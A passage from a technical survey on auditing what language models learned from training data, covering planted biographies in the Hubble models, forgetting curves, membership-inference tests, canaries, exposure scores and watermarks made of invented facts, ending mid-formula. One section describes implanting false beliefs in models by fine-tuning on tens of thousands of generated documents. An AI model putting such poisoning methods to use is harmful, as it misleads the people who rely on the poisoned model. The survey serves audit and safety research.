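One could object that a model cannot be ignorant that Dora Sloan was born in Phoenix, because she does not exist and the statement is not a fact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this problem by calling such statements "ficts", which their prompt defines as facts about fictitious stories.

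The objection is weaker when somebody has written the entity's story down. It is true that Sloan's biography gives Phoenix as her birthplace, just as it is true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories. A model can know or not know what a text contains. This is also the case for a withheld biography, since its contents are definite even though a model that has not seen them does not know them.

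This objection has more force against PhantomBench, which uses invented names without inventing any facts about them. The question of what causes "levamisole dermatitis" has no correct answer because, as far as anyone knows, nothing has that name. A test with such names can therefore show whether a model invents details, but not whether it lacks a particular piece of information.

This affects which replies a test should accept as correct, because one of the following replies can be true when another is false. "I do not know" describes the model's state, "it does not exist" is a claim about the world, and "I have no record of it" is most naturally a claim about what was in the model's training data.

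| What the question is about | "I do not know" | "It does not exist" | "I have no record of it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented entity, withheld | Correct, unless the model can infer the answer | True as far as the makers know | Correct |
| An invented entity, planted | Correct only if the model did not learn the fact | True, but wrong by the answer key | False |
| A real entity absent from the training data | Correct, unless the model can infer the answer | False | Correct |

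A model can be unable to tell a withheld invention from an obscure real thing, since neither was in its training data. A model that answers "it does not exist" to every unfamiliar name would do very well on a test made up only of inventions, but it would also deny the existence of real villages and rare diseases. A test should give credit for that answer only if it also includes obscure real entities and penalizes the answer when it is given for them. The exception is a name from a category whose members the model has learned completely. For example, a model can safely reply that there is no chemical element between carbon and nitrogen.

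A model cannot search its training data, so it cannot verify the reply "I have no record of it." The reply fits the withholding design because the testers have tried to keep the entity out of the training data. But if the model was trained on a biography once and retained nothing, the reply is false as a statement about the data, though "I don't recall anything by that name" would be true.

"I do not know" is the safest answer to require. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this requirement in their screening, where the prompt told GPT-4o to return a fixed "unknown" code if it did not have the answer. But the requirement is too strict for facts that a model can partly infer. If a model that has never read about Dora Sloan is asked for her nationality, the best reply would be that it doesn't know who she is, but that her name suggests an English-speaking country.

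## How much planting it takes for a model to learn a fact

Whether a model learns a biography that an auditor plants in its training data depends on how often the biography appears, how much other text the model trains on, when in training the copies appear, and how large the model is. Hubble, the set of models that Wei and colleagues released in October 2025, varies all four.

### Hubble's design

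The core of Hubble is eight models, which have either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination of model size and amount of text has a "standard" model trained without the insertions and a "perturbed" model trained with them. If the two models differ by more than chance, the insertions are the cause.

The insertions include passages from popular and obscure books, recent Wikipedia articles, chat logs, and questions from standard tests. They also include biographies, some of invented people such as Dora Sloan and others taken from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A random draw set how many times each item appears, and it favoured low numbers. For every item that appears 256 times, about ten appear once and 28 never appear.

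Wei and colleagues placed each text between two ordinary documents and formatted it like any other web page. They first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that a text inserted once would appear only once. The inserted copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. An average insertion has about 98 tokens, so 16 copies make up roughly one in every 64 million tokens of the smaller corpus.

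Planting so many things at once could confound the results, so Wei and colleagues trained three more models with 1 billion parameters, each with only one category of insertions. These models behaved like the one trained on all the categories together.

The random draw went wrong for one test set, ELLie, which is about sentences with missing words. Many of its items share a first sentence, and the draw gave these near-copies different doses. The perturbed models therefore got more than half of the supposedly withheld items right, while the standard models got almost none. When making withheld twins, grouping related items before the draw and giving each group a single dose would help prevent this.

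### Dose, dilution and size

Models memorize more as the number of planted copies rises, but the number at which memorization becomes visible depends on the material and how it is measured. Perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on questions from three of the standard tests after a single exposure. When Wei and colleagues planted one of two sentences with the same meaning, the models began to prefer the planted version at about four copies. At four copies, the 8-billion-parameter model also had detectably lower loss on Wikipedia passages, but it began to reproduce them word for word only at 16.

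The same dose has less effect in a larger corpus. The models trained on 500 billion tokens received the same insertions as those trained on 100 billion, but their memorization rose more slowly with dose on nearly every task. Larger models memorized more than smaller ones at the same dose, and they showed signs of memorization at lower doses.

This makes it hard to apply Hubble's numbers to commercial models, which are larger and train on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times Hubble's smaller corpus. If only the concentration of copies mattered, a model would need 2,400 copies in Llama 3's corpus to match 16 in Hubble's smaller one. But Wei and colleagues tested only two corpus sizes and no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

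Results for real facts suggest that large models need much less than that. Calderon and colleagues found no sign of storage for 85% of their Wikipedia facts in Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, but for only 23% in the one with 27 billion. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, against 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and developers may well give Wikipedia extra weight. An auditor who wants to know how much planting a particular model needs will have to measure it on that model or a closely related one.

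### Early text fades

Hubble also includes six models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, for which Wei and colleagues confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread evenly. Wei and colleagues also tested versions of the models saved during training. Memorization of items inserted 256 times rose while the insertions were under way and then declined.

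The late insertions lasted best, presumably because little training followed them. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights, had fallen to about 25% of its peak by the start of the last quarter of training, so each late copy changed the weights less. A smaller learning rate therefore cannot explain why the early items faded.

In 2024, Chang and colleagues had measured this fading step by step. They inserted 120 invented passages either once or ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps, and the repeats were either identical or paraphrased. Let $\ell$ be the log probability that the model gives to a key phrase. The share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak is

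$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

$R$ starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. Chang and colleagues found that it falls in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of $t$, so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. This is logarithmic decay, although they call it a power law. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the gains from the two methods were similar.

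Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold". If the gain from one exposure to a fact disappears completely before the next exposure, the model will never learn the fact, however long training continues. This would help to explain why dilution works, since sixteen evenly spaced copies are about 6 billion tokens apart in Hubble's smaller corpus and about 31 billion apart in the larger one.

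The threshold is an extrapolation, and Chang and colleagues expect it to vary with factors such as the number of related facts in the data. It also depends on the training setup. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated point at which the model completely loses what it learned came dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens.

An auditor therefore needs to know when the planted items appeared in training, as well as how often. TOFU's invented authors are an especially easy case because the model learns about them in fine-tuning, with little or no later training to weaken what it learned. A test that finds all of them might still miss a person whose biography appeared early in pretraining.

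### What the question supplies

Accuracy depends heavily on how much information the prompt provides. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was nearly 100% accurate when the prompt included most of the other facts, but much less accurate when it included only the name.

Models also did better on some facts than others from the same biography. Given a name, a nationality and a list of candidates, models at high doses almost always picked the right answer for most facts, but they picked the right occupation less than half the time. When they had to write the answer themselves, they generally did worse on facts that came later in the biography. Email addresses were an exception, and models could reproduce them with every type of prompt. A test that finds someone's email address may therefore still miss their occupation.

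A probe can miss a fact that a model has stored. When prompted with only a person's name, the models continued with a generic statement about the person instead of the random identifier they had stored. A better prompt might have elicited the identifier.

Some probes detect learning in only one direction. In the planted chat logs, invented usernames belong to people with particular hobbies and tastes. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models picked the right description little more often than chance. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% by chance.

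A model can even do worse on a probe the more often it has seen the planted material. This happened when Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, in multiple-choice form and later tested the perturbed model on them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. A tester who used only the fill-in-the-blank format would have concluded that the model had never seen these questions.

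The insertion records thus show only that a model was exposed to a fact, and a wrong answer does not prove that the model never learned the fact or has forgotten it. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their measurements as lower bounds on what the models memorized. Similarly, the finished model failed the probes for items planted in the first quarter of training, but it may have kept traces that other probes would find.

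The gap that Calderon and colleagues found between storage and recall of real facts is wider for obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. This 21-percentage-point difference is much larger than the 5-point difference in storage. For models of this strength, rarity seems to hurt recall more than storage, so an auditor who asks simple questions about an obscure person should expect to miss many details the model has stored.

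Letting models reason before answering recovers some facts they otherwise fail to recall. Questions that reversed the order of the original text were harder than direct ones when models had to produce their own answers, but no harder as multiple choice. Running Calderon and colleagues' full set of questions on a leading model costs about $500, so thorough probing is affordable at least for a few thousand facts.

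### Facts and wording

Planting the same text many times may teach a model the wording better than the facts. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data in which every copy of an invented biography was worded differently. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the versions, and a program checked that each one still contained all the facts.

At high doses, the larger model trained on varied wording was better than the model trained on identical copies at picking out facts from the name alone. When the prompt supplied the rest of the original biography, it was worse, scoring 89% against 100%. This would be expected if varied wording ties the facts to the person while identical copies tie each sentence to its neighbours. The smaller model trained on varied wording could not write out the facts in its own answers.

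Paraphrasing did not help the same two models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After training on reworded versions of its questions, they scored no better than chance on the originals.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared facts and wording differently, by training models on either the documents in FictionalQA or the outlines behind them. GPT-4o wrote an outline of each event before writing the documents about it. The outlines list the people, places and other details plainly and leave out everything else. Models trained on the outlines memorized them almost perfectly, with a loss near zero, but still improved less on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on the documents.

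The comparison is not quite fair, because the models saw each outline far more often than each document. The training set had only about 66 outlines, and fictional text always made up about 5% of each batch. The result could therefore reflect too much repetition as well as too little variety. Part of the documents' advantage may also be the improvement that carried over to events the models had never read about. Still, a model can clearly memorize a text almost perfectly and improve little on questions about it.

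The loss on held-out documents also suggests that more repetition can be counterproductive. It fell at first, as training on some documents made others easier to predict, then rose as the models memorized the exact wording of their training documents. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share of fictional text to 50% or 100%, the models appeared to memorize from the start.

The planted items should resemble what the auditor is trying to detect. Identical copies suit a poem that hundreds of websites have reproduced. For a private person whom a few pages describe in different words, the auditor should plant a few differently worded texts. Adding copies of one text until the test succeeds would show only that the test works on heavily repeated text.

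### Whether planted facts are stored like ordinary ones

A model may hold a planted fact differently from facts it learned in the normal way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. Most were falsehoods about real things, which are harder to plant than facts about an invented person because the model has already learned something that contradicts them.

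Slocum and colleagues say that a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement. Most of the planted claims did well on the first two criteria. A model trained on documents which said that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven. The researchers also asked for estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. The most absurd claims were more fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

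For the internal comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the planted claims as true. For a stricter test, the team planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained classifiers to separate truth from falsehood across planted and unplanted material. These classifiers identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

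This is fairly encouraging for planting, because the claims about later events are the most like claims about an invented entity, in that nothing the model has learned contradicts them. But 40,000 documents about one claim is far more than Hubble used for any planted text, and the result may not hold for a biography that appears 16 times.

The classifiers may also have relied on the documents' style. Slocum and colleagues found more words expressing surprise in their generated text than in ordinary web pages, and suspect that the classifiers used this difference. An auditor who uses planted facts to calibrate a test of a model's internal activations runs the same risk, because the test may detect traces of the generator's style and then miss facts that the model learned from text written by people.

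### Planting can change what it measures

Planting can also affect how a model treats names unrelated to the planted text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this in Qwen3-8B with Nutter and colleagues' real-or-fictional test. They used 24 invented names, each paired with a real one of the same type. For example, the invented mineral orrenite is paired with olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. A name's score is again the probability the model gives to "real" rather than "fictional", and separation is the gap between the average scores of the real and the invented names.

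Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of the model, each on roughly 10,000 documents about a single false claim. They also trained one model on documents covering about 1,000 claims, with the relevant claim stated in the prompt before each document.

| Qwen3-8B | Score for real names | Score for invented names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
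| Trained on many claims, each stated in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Almost all of the change was in the invented names, whose average score rose from under 1% to 34% after training on one false claim. The models did not become less likely to treat real things as real. Famous fictional names such as Hogwarts were much less affected, with separation falling from 0.992 to 0.925. Training on confident documents about something untrue seems to have made the models more likely to treat an unfamiliar name as real.

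The method with the claim in the prompt did less damage, possibly because that model's training also included ordinary instructions with answers from the original model. With only 24 pairs of names, the 95% confidence interval for its separation runs from 0.755 to 0.916 and overlaps with the original model's, so the smaller drop is uncertain. The interval for the models trained on one claim, from 0.534 to 0.705, does not overlap with the original's.

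A shift of this kind would distort a test of whether a model admits ignorance. If an auditor plants some invented people in a model and then asks it about withheld ones, the model may fabricate more than it would have before the planting. Standard benchmarks would not reveal the shift; Sutradhar and Roger found no clear change in their models' scores on three of them.

Hubble's perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general tests, but by the same reasoning, that does not rule out such a shift. Any such shift may be small, since the insertions made up less than a thousandth of the training text and most were not about invented things. Asking both models in each Hubble pair the real-or-fictional questions would be an easy way to settle the matter. In the meantime, an auditor can plant items in one copy of a model to measure a test's sensitivity and use an unplanted copy to measure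 honesty.

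## What canary and membership tests prove, and what they leave open

Unless auditors trained a model themselves, they have to judge from its behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. This is called membership inference. It can provide very strong evidence that a model saw a text, provided someone chose part of the text at random before training. Evidence that a model did not see a text is usually much weaker, because the tests miss most texts that a model saw only once or a few times.

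### Why ordinary text has no known false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, treat membership inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose a developer has collected a dataset that contains the text $x$, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete $x$ before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it, and the alternative is that the model trained on it. The auditor computes a number $T$ from the model $f$ and the text, most often the loss, and reports the text as seen if $T$ falls in a chosen region $S$, such as all losses below some threshold. The false positive rate is

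$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right],$$

where $D_0$ is the dataset without $x$. The probability is over the random elements of training, such as the order of the texts. Sensitivity is the same probability for models trained with $x$.

For small models, researchers can estimate the false positive rate directly by training many of them without $x$ and counting how often the test classifies $x$ as seen. Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can do this for it, because they would need the full dataset, the training procedure and an enormous amount of computing power.

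Instead, researchers usually run the test on texts from after the model's training cutoff, which it cannot have seen. But this measures how one model responds to other texts, not how models trained without $x$ respond to $x$. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without $x$ happen to have a low loss on it, while every later text gets a high loss. The false positive rate estimated from the later texts is then zero, but the true rate is 50%.

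Later texts also mention later events, and a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Das and others in which simple classifiers beat the published membership tests on several benchmarks. The classifiers never queried the model, so they can only have used differences between the texts.

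Auditors can make the two groups more alike by taking texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but the earlier group may then contain no texts the model was trained on. The training data of OpenLLaMA, an open model, ends in February 2023, but its developers may have collected the scientific preprints in it much earlier. If so, preprints from the last month before the cutoff would be missing from the training data, and a test on them could not detect any training texts.

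Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This fails because publishing a text changes other texts. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because Wikipedia mentions him so often. To measure the false positive rate properly, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the web and retrain the model. For the same reason, a chatbot may be able to summarize a book it was not trained on, although some authors have used such summaries as evidence against OpenAI.

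### The rank test

Canaries avoid these problems. Before publishing anything, the auditor draws $x$ uniformly at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of alternatives, then publishes $x$ and withholds the rest. Once the model exists, the auditor computes its loss on every member of $\mathcal{X}$ and sorts them from lowest to highest. If $x$ is among the top $k$, the auditor reports it as seen. Zhang and colleagues prove that

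$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

To prove this, suppose that the model did not train on $x$ and that nothing in its training data depended on which alternative the auditor drew. The draw and the model are then independent, so we can treat the draw as if it happened after training. For any finished model, the order of the alternatives is fixed and at most $k$ of them can be in the top $k$ places, so a uniform draw picks one of those with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This bound holds for every model that training could have produced, so it also holds on average over them.

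Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 possible identifiers at random and hides it in the code of a web page. An auditor then ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model has not seen the hidden identifier, the chance that the identifier ranks first is at most 0.1%, and the chance that it ranks in the top ten is at most 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. These limits hold even if the model assigns higher probability to some identifiers, because the newspaper was no more likely to pick those. With a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities, so the limit can be far lower. An auditor can save work by ranking the number against a random sample, but first place against 999 others still supports only the 0.1% figure.

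The bound holds only if the auditor fixes $k$ before looking at the ranks, and an auditor who tests 100 canaries at the 1% level should expect about one false alarm. To convince a court, the auditor would also need to show that the draw was random and came before the test, for instance by publishing a hash in advance. The canary must also be something nobody will quote or discuss. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random-looking string that only a web crawler would read. If the string ranks first, the training data very probably contained it, although the developer may have got it from another site that copied the page.

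A similar argument applies when a model reproduces a text word for word. If an auditor tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and the text is one of $|\mathcal{U}|$ about equally plausible continuations, the chance of a false positive is roughly $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a news story, but over two or three sentences there are so many that chance is not a credible explanation for an exact match.

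### Exposure

Researchers often convert a canary's rank into an exposure score, which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2019. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, gives the formula

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 n - \log_2 \text{rank},$$

where $n$ is the number of withheld alternatives. A canary that beats all of 1,000 alternatives has an exposure of about 10, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. The units are bits, as with the guessability of a fact. An unseen canary reaches an exposure of $e$ or more with a probability of about $2^{-e}$, so a score of 3 is about as surprising as three heads in a row.

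Exposure is easy to misread because its baseline is above zero. If a model has memorized nothing, the median exposure of a large group of canaries is about 1 and the mean is about 1.44. The mean is higher because a few canaries rank high by luck. A reported average exposure of 1.4 is therefore no evidence of memorization.

Jagielski also shows how to turn exposure into error rates. Suppose the auditor reports any string as seen if its loss is below that of the median planted canary. This rule flags half of the planted canaries, so its sensitivity is 50%. If the median canary has an exposure of 5, the rule also flags one in 32 withheld strings, a false positive rate of about 3%. If the median canary has an exposure of 1, the rule flags half of the withheld strings, so the test is no better than chance.

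### Watermarks made of invented facts

Developers can filter out random strings, and many commercial developers do not release the model probabilities that the rank test needs. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses invented facts as canaries. Its main example is a dish called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. The researchers had a language model list 50 candidates for each of these four attributes and picked one from each list at random, which allows 6.25 million combinations, or about 22.6 bits.

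Cui and colleagues test a model by comparing its loss on the true combination with its loss on 1,000 random ones, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey. They measure how many standard deviations the true combination's loss is below the average, and treat 1.7 as significant at the 5% level. This threshold assumes that the losses follow a bell curve, which Cui and colleagues found to be approximately true. Ranking the true combination among the others would give Zhang and colleagues' bound without that assumption.

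In models with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, the watermark was significant at every document length they tried once they had planted 256 documents. It grew weaker as they expanded the training data to a billion tokens. They also trained OLMo-7B, a larger open model that had finished pretraining, on another 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. The true combination was then 5.4 standard deviations below the average, and still 4.6 below after further training on TriviaQA questions.

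At that point Cui and colleagues could check the watermark by asking the model about the pie. They asked each question 100 times, and on average 76.5% of the answers contained the right attribute. Anyone with access to a chatbot could run this test, which makes it the most practical of the canary methods for commercial models.

Invented facts are also harder to filter out than random strings or repeated sentences. A filter that measured how often each phrase occurred and how predictable it was could easily detect the strings and repeated sentences, but it could not tell the pie documents from ordinary text, because each one was worded differently.

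A readable fact can spread in ways a random string will not. Cui and colleagues propose hiding the planted documents from human visitors to a site, which would help. But their paper states where Heritage Pie comes from, so anyone who wants to use the method now needs a new fictional dish.

### How often the tests miss a text the model saw

If a model cannot identify where Heritage Pie comes from, it may have been trained on none of the documents, or on too few of them. The same ambiguity arises when a model cannot reproduce the identifying strings that benchmark makers put in their test files. *AgentFairBench*, a 2026 benchmark, describes its own string as "a tripwire, not a contamination test". To interpret a negative result, an auditor needs to know how often the test detects items that the model was trained on.

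Wei and colleagues measured this on the largest Hubble model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. They used four tests. The first uses the model's loss on the text, and the second divides that loss by the text's compressed size to adjust for repetition. The other two, Min-K% and Min-K%++, use only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They report each test's AUC, the chance that it scores a random planted item above a random withheld one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. The table shows the highest AUC of the four tests.

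| Copies in training | Biographies of invented people | Passages from unpopular books | Questions from the MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.813 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best membership test ranks a biography that the model saw once above a withheld one only 57% of the time. Even this figure slightly overstates what an auditor can expect, because an auditor has to choose a test in advance and the best one varies with the number of copies. Min-K%++ did best on biographies with one or four copies, but plain loss did better at 16. With a single copy, plain loss ranked the seen biography higher only 53.8% of the time.

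We can estimate a test's sensitivity at a particular false positive rate from its AUC if we assume that the scores of planted and withheld items follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 5%, an AUC of 0.571 then corresponds to a sensitivity of about 8%, an AUC of 0.686 to 17%, and an AUC of 0.897 to 56%. By this estimate, the test would miss more than 40% of the biographies that the model had seen 16 times.

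Other open models give similar or worse results. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used versions of Pythia, a family of open models, saved more than 95% of the way through one full pass over the training data. These models had trained on the texts before that point but not on those after it, and the two groups of texts were otherwise alike. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no existing test had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

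Perhaps the tests are just poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. In most experiments they compared the target model with 128 reference models, about half of which had trained on any given text. They fitted one bell curve to the losses of the models that had seen the text and another to the losses of those that had not, then checked which curve better matched the target's loss. No outsider could afford to train the reference models needed to run this test on a commercial model.

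Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model was trained as usual, with one pass through an amount of text suited to its size. The best result was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model gave only 0.553. The highest scores were unreliable too, since 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to have been seen had not been in the training data. Repetition helped, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model made two passes through half as much text.

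Banaei and colleagues had an even better comparison for their test. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, replacing a small part of the text with their own documents. From each of 7,814 matched pairs, they randomly chose one document to insert and held back the other. They used the developer's original model as a control, since it had trained on the same text in the same order apart from these replacements.

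For the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. The bell-curve estimate would have been about 10%, so that estimate can be much too high. A refined score detected 8.8%, and using separate thresholds for preprints, Wikipedia pages and forum posts raised this to 31.4%. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing.

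These conditions were favourable in other ways. The inserted documents averaged about 5,400 tokens per copy, about 55 times as long as Hubble's insertions, and a long document provides more evidence than a short biography. They also came in the last stage of pretraining, so little later text could weaken their effect. The test began to catch most of the repeated preprints between four and eight exposures, at the same false positive rate.

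Preprints that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 per token on average, because the model had trained on other preprints. Inserted preprints improved by only a further 0.023. An auditor who compared the two models without held-back preprints as a control would have mistaken the improvement across all preprints for evidence that the model had seen particular ones.

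### What a negative result is worth

Bayes' rule turns these error rates into a probability. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model saw the item. If the test has sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $a$ and does not report the item as seen, the probability becomes

$$\Pr(\text{seen} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

The table applies this to an item that had an even chance of being in the training data. The rows for the weak and strong tests are illustrations, and the other two are based on the experiments.

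| Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Chance the model saw the item, after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 documents seen once, compared with the twin | 3.8% | 1% | 79% | 49% |
| Hubble biographies seen 16 times (bell-curve estimate) | 56% | 5% | 92% | 32% |
| Strong test | 99% | 5% | 95% | 1% |

The asymmetry is clearest in the OLMo 2 test. A positive result is fairly good evidence that the model saw a document, but a negative result is almost no evidence that it didn't, because the test misses 96% of the documents the model saw. Lowering the false positive rate makes a positive result more convincing, but a negative result remains weak evidence, and a stricter threshold usually weakens it further by lowering the test's sensitivity.

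A positive result is also less likely to be correct when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that a test with an AUC of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 20% at a 1% false positive rate might be useless in practice. If only one in 1,000 candidates was in the training data, about 98% of that test's positives would be false. A canary drawn from a billion alternatives avoids this problem because its false positive rate can be far lower than any reasonable prior probability that it was in the training data.

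Auditors often test many items and find nothing. A useful shortcut for this case is the rule of three. If a test recovers none of $n$ independent items, we can be 95% confident that its recovery rate on items of that kind is below about $3/n$. For 300 items, the exact bound comes from solving

$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives $r \approx 1\%$. The three in the rule comes from the fact that $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$.

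The bound applies only to that test and that kind of item. If 300 direct questions about minor politicians produce no right answers, a different prompt may still produce some, and questions about minor footballers may produce many. The items must also be independent, so twenty questions about each of 15 people are closer to 15 items than to 300.

Most importantly, the rule gives an upper limit only on the share of items the test recovers, which may be much smaller than the share the model knows. If the model knows a share $q$ of the items and the test recovers a share $s$ of those (its sensitivity), the test recovers $qs$ of all the items. If the rule's upper limit on $qs$ is $r$, then $q$ can be as high as $r/s$. With no recoveries among 300 items, $r$ is about 1%, so the model could know up to about 1% of the items if the test's sensitivity is 99%, or up to about 10% if it is 10%.

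To show that a test has at least 99% sensitivity, the auditor would, by the same rule, have to plant about 300 comparable items, confirm that the model learned them, and detect every one. If the bounds on the sensitivity and the recovery rate each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%.

### What stronger tests change

The most useful recent improvement is to test documents together. If training made each document slightly more predictable, the small gains add up while the random differences between documents partly cancel. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate. With 20 documents, the AUC reached 0.990.

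This also makes negative results more informative. A negative from a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate lowers the chance that the model saw the collection from 50% to about 17%. But the model may still have seen one or two of the documents. The calculation also assumes the exact twin. A model someone else trained on the same data in a different order is nearly as good and needs 14 pairs, while a version of the target saved before its last stage of training needs 87. An outsider is unlikely to have any of these for a commercial model.

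Most of the evidence survives chat training. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the developer's full procedure for turning OLMo 2 into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained, as did 74% of the AUC's advantage over guessing.

Other methods try to get more evidence out of a single document. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the target model further. They show it the start of a text, let it write continuations, and reward those that resemble either the real continuation or passages from other texts. The method assumes that a model learns to reproduce a text more easily if it has already seen it. On pairs of older and newer versions of Wikipedia articles, it achieved an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.457 for the plain loss.

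On preprints used to train the open model Olmo 3, the method reached 0.924, but the unseen preprints were all more recent than the seen ones. Min-K%++ scored 0.374 on the same preprints, so it usually rated the unseen ones as more familiar. This reversal suggests that the groups differ in more than membership, which may also explain part of the 0.924. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Still, its gains on the Wikipedia articles suggest that weights can contain traces that ordinary tests miss.

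Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, also use the model's weights. They adjust the weights by one step to make a text less probable, then measure how much the model's internal activations shift. They report large improvements over earlier tests, but they had first fine-tuned the models on the texts the test was supposed to find. The comparison texts were questions about later events, or questions paired with wrong answers. A model could well react differently to right and wrong answers without having trained on either, so these results provide little evidence about membership in pretraining data.

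In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) replace reference models with items similar to the target. If the model is much more confident about the target than about these neighbours, it probably trained on the target. They have tried this only on image classifiers, and had to search for suitable neighbours or generate them. An auditor who plants invented people might be able to use the withheld twins as neighbours, since they come from the same random process.

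Differential privacy is a different way to support a negative claim. It is a property of some training methods, usually achieved by adding noise, that limits how much any one text can affect the model. As Jagielski explains, it guarantees that

$$\frac{s}{a} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

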